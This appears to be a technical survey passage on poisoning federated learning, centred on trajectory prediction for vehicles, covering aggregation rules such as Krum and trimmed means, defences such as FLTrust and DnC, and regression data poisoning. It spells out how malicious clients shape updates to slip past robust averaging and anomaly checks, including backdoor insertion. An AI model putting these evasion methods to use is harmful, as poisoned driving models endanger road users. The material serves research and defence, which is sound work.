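# Stealthy untargeted model poisoning in federated regression, with vehicle trajectory prediction as the main case

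## How vehicles train a shared prediction model, and where a malicious one can interfere

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or machines that collected it. Phones, hospitals or cars each train a copy of the model on their own records and send the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. Toyota and Ford have since explored the method for object detection and turn-signal prediction, according to *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024).

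Because the records stay on the vehicles, the server cannot directly check how a participant arrived at its result. A malicious participant can send a falsified result, an attack researchers call model poisoning. Most published attacks target classifiers, which choose a label from a list, rather than regression models, which predict a quantity, such as where a car will be three seconds from now. A stealthy untargeted attack on a regression model makes its predictions worse in general, while the falsified result still resembles one from an honest participant.

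### One round of training

The participants are the clients, and the shared model that the server holds at a given moment is the global model. Training goes in rounds. In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues there are $K$ clients, and round $t$ has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the global model $w_t$, which is just a long list of numbers (the model's parameters).
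2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own $n_k$ examples, usually going through them several times in small batches.
3. The client sends back its trained model $w_{t+1}^k$, or the difference between that model and $w_t$. Either one counts as its update.
4. The server averages the models it receives, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and the average becomes the next global model.

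As a formula, with $S_t$ for the set of clients in the round:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad m_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The sum includes only the clients in the round. Earlier versions summed over all $K$ clients, which an erratum in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* (2016) corrects. The formula a server uses in step 4 is its aggregation rule, and this one is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) ranks it as the most widely used aggregation rule.

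Averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't generally produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two was a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In federated learning, all the clients in a round start from the same $w_t$, so their honest updates are variations on one model. An attacker who wants to blend in can also start from $w_t$.

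McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems outside the scope of their paper. A toy example shows why later work took up the problem. Suppose the whole model is a single number, and ten clients with equal amounts of data each send one. Nine send 1.0 and one sends 11.0. The average is (9 × 1.0 + 11.0) / 10 = 2.0, so one client in ten has doubled the result. That client could have produced any average it wanted. If it expects the others to send about 1.0 and wants an average of $T$, it sends $10T - 9$. For an average of 5.0, it sends 41.

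A server that inspected the ten numbers would notice a 41 among the ones. It would have much more trouble noticing a 1.1, but that only moves the average to 1.01. The attacker therefore has to give up influence to resemble the honest clients, and any robust aggregation rule (one built to limit the influence of abnormal updates) makes this tradeoff worse for the attacker. But real models have millions of parameters, and many small changes in a well-chosen direction may change the predictions a lot. Each round also starts from the model the previous round produced, so small changes can accumulate, although the honest clients' training works against them.

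### Predicting a quantity instead of a label

A classifier assigns an image to a category, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign", while a regression model outputs one or more numbers. Garg and colleagues list some of the regression tasks in a self-driving car: estimating distance and predicting speed, time to collision, and trajectory.

An attack can't push a classifier's accuracy below zero, and an untargeted attack usually can't push it much below the level of random guessing, which is about 10% for ten equally common classes. Going lower is possible in principle, but the model would have to be systematically wrong. A regression model's error has no such limit, so a predicted position can be off by 3 metres, 3 kilometres or a distance that makes no physical sense. The designer can prevent this by bounding the outputs, for instance with a final function that squeezes them into a fixed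 range. The trajectory predictor on which Garg and colleagues tested their untargeted attack, FLStealth, has no activation function after its last layer, so its outputs aren't bounded this way.

Because regression error has no upper limit, one bad round can dominate an average. Suppose someone tests a model after each of ten rounds. If its accuracy is 90% in nine rounds and 10% in the other, the mean is 82%, and one can guess roughly what happened. If instead its error is 3 in nine rounds and 3,000 in the other, the mean is 302.7, which is far from the error in any round and about the same as for a model with an error of 300 throughout. (Classifiers have a training loss that is also unbounded, but people mostly report accuracy.) When a regression paper reports a huge average error under attack, it's worth checking how many rounds or runs produced it, since it may be only a few.

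An attacker also can't swap class labels, which is the simplest way to corrupt a classifier's training data (for example, by labeling stop signs as speed limit signs). Continuous targets have no classes, as Garg and colleagues point out, so the attacker has to alter them some other way, such as by moving points of a path. The attacker can then choose the direction and distance of the change, which label swapping doesn't allow. The attacker can also leave the data alone and change the model's parameters directly.

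### What a trajectory predictor takes in and puts out

The trajectory predictors discussed here are of two main kinds. One takes a camera image and outputs the path the car itself should follow. FLStealth attacked a predictor of this kind. The other takes the recent tracks of surrounding road users, usually with a map, and predicts where they will go. *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind to predict three seconds of future positions from two seconds of past positions and a map, at ten positions per second. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction through LoRA Federated Training* (Travagliati and Merani, 2026) uses 8 past positions of pedestrians over four seconds to predict their next 12 over six seconds.

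Two errors are standard. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over all predicted points. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point only. For one trajectory with $T$ points, true positions $x_t$ and predictions $\hat{x}_t$:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{x}_T - x_T \rVert_2$$

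Suppose a car drives straight ahead and its true positions are 10, 20 and 30 metres down the road. The model predicts the forward distances correctly but drifts to the left by 0.3, 1.2 and 3.0 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these three errors, 4.5 / 3 = 1.5 metres, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the last of them, 3.0 metres. For a test set, each metric is averaged across trajectories.

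Many papers also report a miss rate, the fraction of predictions that end up further than some threshold from the truth. With a threshold of 2 metres, the example above is a miss. If a poisoned model put the third point 3,000 metres to the left, the ADE would jump to 1,000.5 metres and the FDE to 3,000, but the prediction would still count as one miss. The miss rate is capped at 100%, while the ADE and FDE have no upper limit. Readers given both a miss rate and an ADE could therefore tell whether an attack ruined all the predictions or made a few of them extremely inaccurate.

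Some predictors output several candidate paths, since a car at a junction might go straight or turn. Xie and colleagues score these with minADE and minFDE, which count only the candidate that ends closest to the truth, and they count a miss only if every candidate ends more than 2 metres away. This is a sensible way to handle real ambiguity, but an attack that spoiled every candidate except the closest one would not change these scores.

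### Why a fleet would bother, and what current systems look like

Garg and colleagues give the usual reasons for training in the car: storing everyone's driving data centrally costs money, sending it wirelessly takes bandwidth, and holding it raises privacy problems under European data protection law. Xie and colleagues add that driving data is spread across regions and vehicles, so no single car collects enough of it.

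Travagliati and Merani calculated how long training would occupy the radio channel in a simulation of 20 vehicles, each with between 1.5 and 70 gigabytes of raw sensor data. Uploading all the raw data once would take about 4 days and 4 hours in total. Federated training from scratch would still take 2 days and 15 hours, with 36 rounds and 478 megabytes per upload. Starting with a pretrained model and training only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) saved much more time. Each upload was then 7.8 megabytes, and with five local training rounds per upload the total fell to 27 minutes. The average displacement error was just under 0.59 metres, about a centimetre worse than with central training. These times assume a particular 5G set-up and would differ on a real network, but their order would probably stay the same.

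The study by Xie and colleagues shows what a federated predictor for cars looks like in 2026. They divided the public Argoverse dataset, some 206,000 five-second driving scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami, among simulated vehicles, and trained two existing transformer networks, HiVT and HPNet. In the HiVT experiments a tenth of the clients took part in each round, each client trained for four passes over its data, and training lasted 250 rounds. The validation results for HiVT were:

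| How HiVT was trained | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.685 | 1.028 | 10.4% |
| Federated, random clients | 0.731 | 1.126 | 11.5% |
| One client on its own data | 1.059 | 1.896 | 24.5% |

Federated training recovers most of what central training achieves. The client that trained alone had a minADE of 0.992 after 50 rounds, then got worse as it overfitted to its own roads. So a car has good reason to join and to install whatever global model it receives.

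Their main proposal is to choose clients by their data instead of at random. Their best method, FLTP-DR, fills part of each round with the clients whose scenes are most complex (many left turns, high speeds, nearby junctions, dense traffic) and the rest with the clients whose data the current model predicts worst. With HPNet and the most uneven division of data, FLTP-DR reached a minFDE of 0.910 metres, against 1.310 for random selection. On more even data the advantage was smaller, and in minADE it nearly vanished.

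All the simulated clients in this study are honest, and the server combines their models with the same weighted average as the original 2016 algorithm. Both choices are normal for work on prediction accuracy, but they leave a current design for a federated trajectory predictor no more resistant to one client submitting extreme values than the original algorithm was.

### Where the attacker can get in

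Vehicles can mislead one another by broadcasting false positions, without altering any model update. Wang and Yan (2023), in *Federated Learning-based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction against Cyberattacks*, studied several such messages: a fixed point where there is no car, the true position plus a constant or random offset, a random point, and a sudden stop that never happened. In their system, FL-TP, each car trains a network to predict the next five positions of the vehicles around it and to recognise the type of false message it receives. A roadside server then combines the networks, giving more weight to those trained on cleaner data. In simulation with 20 vehicles and an attack share of 75%, plain federated averaging had a position error about two and a half times that of FL-TP and recognised the message type in 19% of cases, compared with 98% for FL-TP.

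Those differences are large, but the threat in FL-TP is contaminated data rather than model poisoning. The cars that train the model are honest, and each car's weight depends on how many false messages its training set contains. A car that falsified its own update could presumably also claim that its data was clean and receive a high weight.

In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update that the client sends back in step 3 of the round, whereas in data poisoning the attacker alters the training examples and then trains normally. Garg and colleagues note that model poisoning can reproduce any data poisoning attack, since the attacker can always train on altered data and send the result. Data poisoning can't reproduce every model poisoning attack, because normal training won't produce every possible list of parameters. People who test defences therefore tend to assume a model poisoner,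 often a "Byzantine" one, meaning a client that may send anything.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on particular inputs and leaves the rest intact. The usual example is a sign detector that works well until somebody puts a certain sticker on a stop sign, which it then classifies as a speed limit sign. Garg and colleagues built a targeted attack on trajectory prediction, in which a red square in the camera image makes the predicted path turn. An untargeted attack has no trigger and makes the model worse on ordinary inputs. It is cruder and in one respect harder to hide, because anyone with decent test data can see that the global model has deteriorated, even if every update looked unremarkable.

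How much an attacker can do depends on what it is assumed to know. A malicious client has its own data, the training procedure, and the current global model in each round it joins, so it can work out what its honest update would have been. If several malicious clients collude, as Garg and colleagues allow, they can compare their honest updates to estimate how much such updates normally vary. An attacker would need luck or a leak to learn the honest clients' updates, the clean data on which the server may test what it receives, or the aggregation rule. If a paper assumes the attacker knows all three, its results describe a worst case and shouldn't be read as a forecast for an attacker who has hacked one car.

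A malicious car's influence also depends on how many rounds it joins. With a tenth of the clients in each round, one car would join about 25 rounds out of 250, but selection rules can change that. In FLTP-DR, clients compute their own complexity scores and report them to the server, so a car that overstated its score could be selected for far more rounds than its share. In the version that always takes the top scorers, it could possibly join every round for which it is a candidate. In FedAvg, a car could give its update more weight by overstating its example count $n_k$, if the server accepts whatever number a client claims. Overstating either number does not make the update itself look more unusual.

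Honest cars also collect different data. One from central Miami and one from a quiet suburb will send different updates, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues name this heterogeneity as something that poisoners exploit. In the toy example, the honest clients all sent 1.0, so even 1.1 was slightly odd. If they had sent values ranging from 0.5 to 1.5, a malicious client could send 1.5 every time and stay within the honest range. An attacker who also knows the aggregation rule can calculate how far an update can be from the others before the server discards it.

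## 2017 to 2021: robust averaging, and updates shaped to pass it

The robust aggregation rules of 2017 and 2018 are based on the assumption that a malicious update has to lie far from the honest ones to do damage, so a server that ignores distant updates should be safe. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) found this assumption in all the attacks and defences they reviewed, then badly damaged models with updates that stayed close to the honest ones. By 2021 researchers could calculate how far an update can stray before a server rejects it. They worked on classifiers, mostly small ones for images, so their accuracy figures are now dated. But the geometric reasoning doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so it also applies to regression.

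### Krum

In the earlier toy example, one client in ten could set the average to any value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general case in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If the server combines the updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single malicious client that knows the other updates can set the result to any value. In their set-up, every client joins every round and sends a gradient (the direction and size of one small training step) instead of a trained model. The honest clients all draw their data from the same source, and the attackers know everything, including the honest updates and the server's rule.

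An obvious repair is to use the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding clients can defeat this rule. One sends an enormous update, which drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends that average. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances to the updates than their average, so the server picks the second client's update.

Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, leaves the distant updates out of the sum. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server does the following:

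1. For each update $u_i$, it finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it. Call this set $N_i$.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them, which gives the score $s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$.
3. It takes the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and discards the rest.

Suppose seven clients each send one number. The five honest ones send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the two malicious ones both send 11. Each score covers the 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours. The 0.9 gets the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. Each 11 has the other 11 at distance zero, but its other two neighbours are honest, so its score is about 190. In general, the condition $n > 2f + 2$ guarantees that a malicious update has at least two honest neighbours, because its score covers at least $f + 1$ neighbours and at most $f - 1$ of them can be malicious.

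Now suppose the two malicious clients send 1.25 instead. Their score is 0.045, the best honest score is 0.055 (for the 1.1), and Krum outputs 1.25, although the honest average is 1.02. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues allows for this. It doesn't show that Krum always selects an honest update, only that a malicious one it selects can't be too far from the true gradient $g$, provided that

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

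Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma$ is the spread of the honest gradients in each parameter, so $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient. The factor $\eta$ depends on the number of clients. For ten clients, two of them malicious, it is 6, so the honest gradients' typical error would have to be less than a sixth of the true gradient's length.

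This demanding condition gets harder to meet as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks near a good solution while the noise from random batches generally doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged that malicious clients can then use the noise to bias the server's choice. Their theorem guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

Krum also discards all but one of the updates. Multi-Krum runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until it has $c$ updates, which it averages. It requires $n - c > 2f + 2$. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) reports that Multi-Krum gives much more accurate global models than Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of Multi-Krum so that, in theory, it tolerates any minority of malicious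 clients.

### Medians and trimmed means

A server can also treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. For the seven numbers above, including the two 11s, the plain average is 3.87, the median is 1.1, and the trimmed mean is 1.17 if the server drops two values at each end. As long as the server drops at least $f$ values at each end, the trimmed mean for each parameter stays within the range of the honest values.

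Even when an aggregation rule keeps every parameter within the range of honest values, small errors in many parameters can add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares error bounds under a mild assumption about the spread of honest gradients. If a share $\epsilon$ of the clients is malicious, the error of both rules can reach the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, while the best possible order is $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With a million parameters ($d = 10^6$), these differ by a factor of 1,000. The better bounds of Yin and colleagues require stronger assumptions about how the honest values of each parameter are distributed. Both rules are still popular, probably because they are simple and fast.

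Robust averaging rules can also discard what honest clients have learned. If three clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each parameter is zero and the global model learns nothing from any of them. Clients with very different data may well produce updates a little like these.

### The room that a distance test leaves

Honest updates to a model with many parameters are far apart. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, each update lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their mean, and any two lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ from each other. With a million parameters, the distance from the mean is about 1,000$\sigma$. An attacker can therefore send the honest mean with one parameter shifted by 1,000$\sigma$, and this update's distances from the mean and from the honest updates will be about the same as those of an honest update.

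*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) described this weakness. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr summarise the result as showing that a shift of about this size in one parameter can be enough to prevent the model from converging. The 2018 paper's remedy, Bulyan, selects updates by running Krum repeatedly, then applies a trimmed mean to each parameter of the selected updates, which removes the extreme value. Bulyan needs at least $4f + 3$ clients to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, and it uses little of what they send. With 51 clients, of which 12 may be malicious, it selects 27 updates and averages only 3 values for each parameter.

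Baruch and colleagues spread the same distance across all the parameters. If the attacker shifts every parameter by one standard deviation, the update again lies $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the honest mean, but no single parameter stands out, so a trimmed mean has no extreme values to remove. When the server averages the updates, the malicious clients' shifts add up because they all point in the same direction, while the honest clients' random deviations from their mean mostly cancel.

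Krum actually favours such updates when several clients send the same one. Take 50 clients, ten of them malicious and identical, each shifted by one standard deviation in every parameter. Krum's score covers 38 neighbours. A malicious update has nine copies of itself at distance zero and 29 honest neighbours at a squared distance of about $2d\sigma^2$, so its score is about $58d\sigma^2$. An honest update has no copies, all 38 of its neighbours are about that far away, and its score is about $76d\sigma^2$. The malicious update wins, although only a fifth of the clients sent it. (This treats the honest spread as equal and independent across parameters, which real networks don't satisfy.)

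### Where z comes from

In the attack of Baruch and colleagues, the malicious clients estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$ across the honest updates. They all send

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

The attacker wants the largest $z$ that still passes. For a median-based rule, the attacker's value should become the median, and four malicious clients out of ten are too few to achieve that on their own. A majority of ten is six, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out. With four honest values below, the four identical malicious ones in the middle and two honest ones above, the median is the malicious value. In general the number of these unwitting supporters is

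$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f$$

which gives 6 − 4 = 2 here. There are six honest clients, and two of them should lie above the malicious value, so four sixths should lie below it. If honest values follow a normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of that distribution less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean, the attacker solves

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - f - s}{n - f} = \frac{4}{6}, \qquad z \approx 0.43$$

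The formula in the first version of *A Little Is Enough* instead divides by the total number of clients, using $(n - s)/n$ = 0.8, which gives $z$ ≈ 0.84. This looks like a mistake, since only honest clients can be supporters. At $z$ = 0.84, each honest client's value has a 20% chance of being above the malicious value. If the clients are independent, at least two of the six are above it 34% of the time. At $z$ = 0.43, this rises to 65%, still short of the high probability that the paper claims.

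Baruch and colleagues did not follow the formula in their experiments either. With 12 malicious clients among 51, the printed formula gives a $z$ of about 0.6, and using the count of honest clients gives 0.36, but they used 1.5 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This value is defensible for Bulyan, because all 12 malicious updates may be among the 27 selected, and the printed formula then gives 1.45. For the trimmed mean alone, 1.5 is above the range in which the derivation predicts success. *FedSECA* (2024), a defence paper, reports that the calculated $z$ was ineffective when a moderate number of clients all joined every round, and sets $z$ by hand to slightly more than 1. It seems best to treat $z$ as a setting that researchers tune, and the derivation as an explanation of why a moderate value can work.

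Moderate values of $z$ did work on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the clients malicious and $z$ = 1, it lost 66% of that accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging, so the server would have done better with no defence. Averaging dilutes the shift, and in the MNIST experiment, 24% of clients shifting their updates by 1.5$\sigma$ moved the average by only 0.36$\sigma$. But a server can't go back to plain averaging, because one client could then control the average with a crude attack. Baruch and colleagues suggest that the attacker assign one client to do this.

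If its own clients' data is representative of all clients' data, this attacker can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ by training honestly on that data, without seeing the honest updates. Later comparisons often give the attacker more information. *FedSECA* calculates both quantities from the honest clients' actual updates, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe the attack as requiring those updates. Such comparisons may therefore overstate how well the attack works with only the attacker's own data.

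A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), playing devil's advocate, asked whether it is a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. The result would be weak if that hypothesis nearly always held. According to the conference abstract, the attack works when the variance between honest updates is high enough, and the same variance appears in Krum's condition. The CIFAR10 results suggest that updates in ordinary training already vary enough, even when the data is evenly distributed. A fleet's data is less evenly distributed, so its updates would presumably vary more.

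### Stealth in the attacker's loss function

Two groups working on targeted attacks had already built stealth into the training of the malicious model in 2018. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, wanted to insert a backdoor, a hidden response to inputs that the attacker chooses. A client that simply trains a model with a backdoor and submits it achieves little, because averaging cancels most of its contribution and the global model soon forgets the rest. They therefore scale the update up. If the attacker wants the next global model to be $X$, it sends

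$$w_t + \gamma\,(X - w_t)$$

with $\gamma$ large enough to cancel the averaging. For ten clients with equal weights, $\gamma$ is 10. The toy example's $10T - 9$ was the same formula for a model of one number. The replacement works best late in training, when the honest clients barely change the model any more and their updates don't interfere.

A tenfold update is conspicuous, of course. Their answer, constrain-and-scale, is to train the malicious model with a loss that has two parts:

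$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{task}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is low when the model does well on ordinary data and on the backdoor. $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ penalizes whatever the server might measure, such as the distance from the global model. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the update less conspicuous but weakens the backdoor. The attacker needs a good guess at $\gamma$ but no access to the honest updates.

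A penalty discourages large updates but does not rule them out. An attacker that knows the server rejects updates longer than some limit $M$ can use that limit as a constraint in training. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes one such attack, in which the attacker plans to multiply its update by $\beta$. The attacker therefore keeps its model within a distance of $M/\beta$ from the global model, moving it back to that boundary whenever a round of training ends outside it. The scaled update then has a length of at most $M$.

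*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker that controls a single client. The attacker wants the model to misclassify a few chosen inputs with high confidence. It also scales up its update, and it tries to pass two checks that a server might run. In the first, the server applies the client's update to the global model and tests whether the result is much less accurate on validation data than the model the other clients produce. In the second, the server measures the distances from the update to all the others and looks for values outside the usual range. To pass, the attacker alternates between training steps towards its own goal and steps that lower the ordinary training loss. It also penalises distance from a typical honest update, which it has to estimate because it can't see the current ones.

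A targeted attacker may be able to pass both checks. An untargeted attacker will find the accuracy check harder to pass than the other, because it measures the damage the attack is meant to do.

### The largest deviation that still passes

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated untargeted attacks as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the malicious updates that do the most harm under the server's rule. They attacked four robust methods and substantially raised the error rates on four datasets. They also adapted two defences against data poisoning, which helped in some cases but not in others. One of these, which rejects updates based on their effect on the loss, comes up again later.

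In their attack on Krum, the attacker averages the honest updates it knows and notes the sign of each parameter in that average. It takes a large step in the direction given by the opposite signs, then halves the step until Krum would select the result. The attacker must know the aggregation rule, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the attack has no noticeable effect without this knowledge. Halving can also miss larger steps that Krum would accept. For example, if Krum would accept any step up to 7 and the attacker starts at 8, it stops at 4.

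Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replaced the halving with a search that narrows in on the largest step that passes. Their malicious update is

$$u_{\text{mal}} = \bar{u} + \gamma\,p$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows, $p$ is a fixed direction and $\gamma$ is the size of the step. If the attacker knows the rule, it can simulate the server and tune $\gamma$ against it. For Multi-Krum, for example, it looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which all the malicious updates still end up in the selection.

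If the attacker doesn't know the rule, it can use the honest updates themselves as a yardstick. The Min-Max attack looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert u_{\text{mal}} - u_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$$

The Min-Sum attack limits the sum of squared distances, again by the worst value among the honest updates:

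$$\sum_i \lVert u_{\text{mal}} - u_i \rVert^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

The Min-Sum condition is equivalent to requiring that the malicious update be no further from the honest average than the most distant honest update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to the honest updates equals a constant plus the number of honest updates times the squared distance from that point to their average. In the toy example, where the honest average is 1.02 and the most distant honest value is 1.4, an attacker who pushes upwards can send at most 1.4. Min-Max gives the same limit there. On real updates, Min-Sum tends to keep the malicious update closer to the average than Min-Max does.

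In the idealised case where all $d$ parameters have the same spread $\sigma$, both conditions allow a step of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, the same distance that the 2018 attack moved a single parameter. The attack in "A Little Is Enough" with $z = 0.43$ moves less than half that distance, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute its weaker results to such needlessly small shifts.

On CIFAR10 with AlexNet, an older image network, they made a fifth of the clients malicious and gave the attacker no access to the honest updates. Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and "A Little Is Enough" lowered it by 30.0. Their own attacks lowered it by 45.6 points when tuned to a known aggregation rule and by 44.5 points when the rule was unknown, so hiding the rule preserved about one point of accuracy.

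The choice of direction also matters. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three: the reverse of the honest average, the reverse of its signs, and the negative of the honest standard deviations. Against Krum, moving against the honest average reduced a classifier of shopping records to random guessing, but on MNIST it made the global model more accurate. They used the most damaging direction for each dataset, but a real attacker would need a realistic copy of the training process to find it.

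Papers disagree on how far these small shifts accumulate over many rounds. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) says that error builds up steadily under "A Little Is Enough". In *PoisonedFL*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue that existing attacks coordinate the malicious clients only within a round, so their effects partly cancel from one round to the next. Both may be right about different attacks. "A Little Is Enough" adds a positive multiple of the standard deviation in every round, whereas an attack that opposes the current honest average changes direction as that average changes.

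The attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know about the honest clients' updates:

| Attack | Aim | Access to honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| One large parameter (El Mhamdi and colleagues) | Untargeted | Sees them all |
| Constrain-and-scale (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Targeted | None needed |
| Alternating minimisation (Bhagoji and colleagues) | Targeted | Estimates them |
| "A Little Is Enough" (Baruch and colleagues) | Either | Estimates mean and spread from its own clients |
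| Attack on Krum (Fang and colleagues) | Untargeted | Sees them or estimates them, and knows the rule |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) | Untargeted | Sees them or estimates them |

Colluding clients can estimate the spread of honest updates by comparing their own, but an attacker with one car has only one honest update and nothing to compare it with. It could train several times on different parts of its data, but those updates would probably vary less than updates from cars in different places, so the attacker would underestimate how far a malicious update can deviate and still pass robust averaging.

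### Two defences that followed

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all compare clients with one another, so they depend on an honest majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues avoided this in *FLTrust* (2020) by giving the server a small clean dataset of its own. In each round the server trains the global model on this data and obtains its own update $u_0$. It then gives every client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $u_0$, with negative values set to zero:

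$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{u_i \cdot u_0}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The server rescales each update to the length of $u_0$ and averages the results, using the trust scores as weights. So an attacker gains nothing from sending a very long update, and an update that points away from the server's gets zero weight. An update at 60 degrees to the server's still gets a score of 0.5, which lets an attacker deviate moderately. Cao and colleagues report that even under attacks adapted to FLTrust, and with a large fraction of the clients malicious, the global model was as good as one trained by FedAvg without an attack. They tested FLTrust on six datasets and left stronger attacks to future work. The server's data has to resemble the clients' data, so a fleet needs clean recordings from the kinds of roads it drives on.

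Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed their own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), to exploit the fact that the malicious updates in the attacks above all deviate in the same direction. To keep the calculation feasible, the server looks at only some of the parameters. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, their first principal component, and discards a fixed share of the updates, choosing those furthest along this direction.

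A rough calculation shows why this works when a distance test fails. If ten of the 50 clients again share the same shift of length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, the variance along that shift is 0.2 × 0.8 × $d\sigma^2$ = 0.16$d\sigma^2$. The honest noise in each update is about as large as the shift, but it spreads over as many directions as there are updates, so the variance in each direction is roughly $d\sigma^2/50$ = 0.02$d\sigma^2$. The variance along the malicious shift is about eight times larger, even though no malicious update is further from the average than an honest one.

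With evenly distributed data from CIFAR10 and VGG11, another image network, DnC reduced the worst loss of accuracy from 32.5 points under earlier rules to 6.3. The most damaging attack was one that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed specifically against DnC. On FEMNIST, a dataset in which each client has one person's handwriting, they claim a substantial advantage only when the attacker can't see the honest updates. Clients with different handwriting presumably also deviate in a few shared directions, which makes the malicious one harder to pick out.

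## 2018 to 2024: poisoning reaches regression, from linear models to steering and network traffic

Regression models have no class labels to swap, so an attacker who corrupts the training data has to pick wrong values instead. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of such attacks on linear regression. In their setting, which is centralized rather than federated, one party collects all the data and fits a linear model to it, and the attacker adds false examples beforehand.

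### Choosing the wrong number

Jagielski and colleagues scaled all inputs and outputs to lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker has to stay in that range. Write $D$ for the clean training data, $P$ for the false examples and $V$ for the clean data on which the attacker measures the damage. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{P}\; \mathrm{Error}(V, \theta_P) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Loss}(D \cup P,\, \theta)$$

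This is one optimisation inside another. The attacker can set only the false examples, not the parameters $\theta_P$, and every change to an example leads the victim to fit a different model. So the attacker moves one false example a little in the direction that raises the error, refits the model, moves on to the next example, and continues until the error stops rising. An exact formula gives this direction for linear regression, but for neural networks the attacker has to approximate it.

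Earlier attacks of this form on classifiers flipped the label once and then adjusted only the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues also adjusted the output value $y$ of each false example. For least-squares regression, the direction in which to move it is the sign of

$$f(x, \theta_P) - f(x, \theta_0)$$

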